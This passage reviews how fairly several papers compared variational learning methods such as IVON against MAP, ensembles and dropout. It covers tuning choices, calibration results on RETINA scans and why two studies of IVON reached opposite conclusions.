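*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, in which IVON diverged on most seeds, has a similar problem in its comparison. With 200 training examples, its search chose $\delta = 0.1$ for IVON. The paper describes $\delta$ as curvature damping, but in IVON it is also the weight decay that sets the prior. If the effective sample size was 200, the prior standard deviation was 0.22, whereas a $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ prior needs $\delta = 0.005$. IVON's main problem was instability. On one seed where it converged, it had a better negative log-likelihood outside the training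 range than the new method (−0.40 against 0.54), but its median over the converged seeds was much worse (2.11 against 0.79).

Band and colleagues tuned the methods more equally, running at least 32 trials for each. They also built ensembles of every method because, as they note, papers often compare an ensemble with a single Bayesian network. Ensembles of three networks showed the same reversal as single networks. The mean-field ensemble scored 85.4 against the MAP ensemble's 90.3 on US scans, but 94.2 against 67.4 on Indian scans with 70% referred. Equal numbers of trials still favour the simpler method somewhat, because a variational network has more settings to search, such as the starting spreads.

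RETINA's MAP baseline was also badly calibrated. Its negative log-likelihood on US scans was 1.27, although always answering 50% would score 0.69. The mean-field network scored 0.91, the deep ensemble 0.60 and dropout 0.29. Part of the problem may be the training loss, which gave extra weight to the rarer class and so distorted the probabilities. Temperature scaling would probably have improved the MAP network's score a good deal, but it would not have changed which scans the network sent to the doctor. With two classes, dividing the output by a positive constant changes the probabilities but keeps the scans in the same order from most to least certain. A variational network can improve this ranking, which temperature scaling cannot do, at least with two classes.

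### The disagreement over IVON

Shen and colleagues found "overwhelming evidence" that variational learning works for large networks, while Cheng and colleagues ranked IVON among the weakest methods they tested. Both papers are careful, and their experiments differ in several ways.

Model scale explains only part of the difference between the two papers' results. Shen and colleagues' largest runs have no counterpart in the later paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose networks for classifying handwritten digits and clothing were small. But both groups also trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. On TinyImageNet, Shen and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 62.7% accuracy with IVON and 61.4% with SGD, and its calibration error was 0.019 with IVON and 0.138 with SGD. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-10, which is an easier task but not a much smaller one.

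Tuning probably matters more, because Cheng and colleagues left the starting curvature $h_0$, to which IVON is sensitive, out of their grid. Shen and colleagues recommend values between 0.01 and 1, a range that changes the starting spread of every weight about tenfold. The grid covered the same three settings for every method, but it could easily have missed IVON's best region. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, which may have hurt it if Cheng and colleagues kept the standard ResNet-18 design.

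Both papers report accuracy, likelihood and calibration, but the two groups used these scores differently. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings by validation accuracy, while IVON's gains over SGD are mainly in likelihood and calibration.

Shen and colleagues' comparison also favors IVON because it measures calibration gains against plain SGD networks. Wenger and colleagues' results suggest that temperature scaling would close much of that calibration gap on familiar images. The accuracy gain would remain, but it is small given that it requires 64 passes.

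Both results can be right, because Shen and colleagues show what IVON can do when its designers set it up, while Cheng and colleagues show what other researchers are likely to find with a modest search. For someone with a small classifier and a few days for tuning, Cheng and colleagues' results deserve more weight, and an ensemble or a temperature-scaled network is the better starting point. For training a large network from scratch, where five separate runs may take too much compute, Shen and colleagues' results are the better guide, mainly because nobody has repeated them with stronger baselines.
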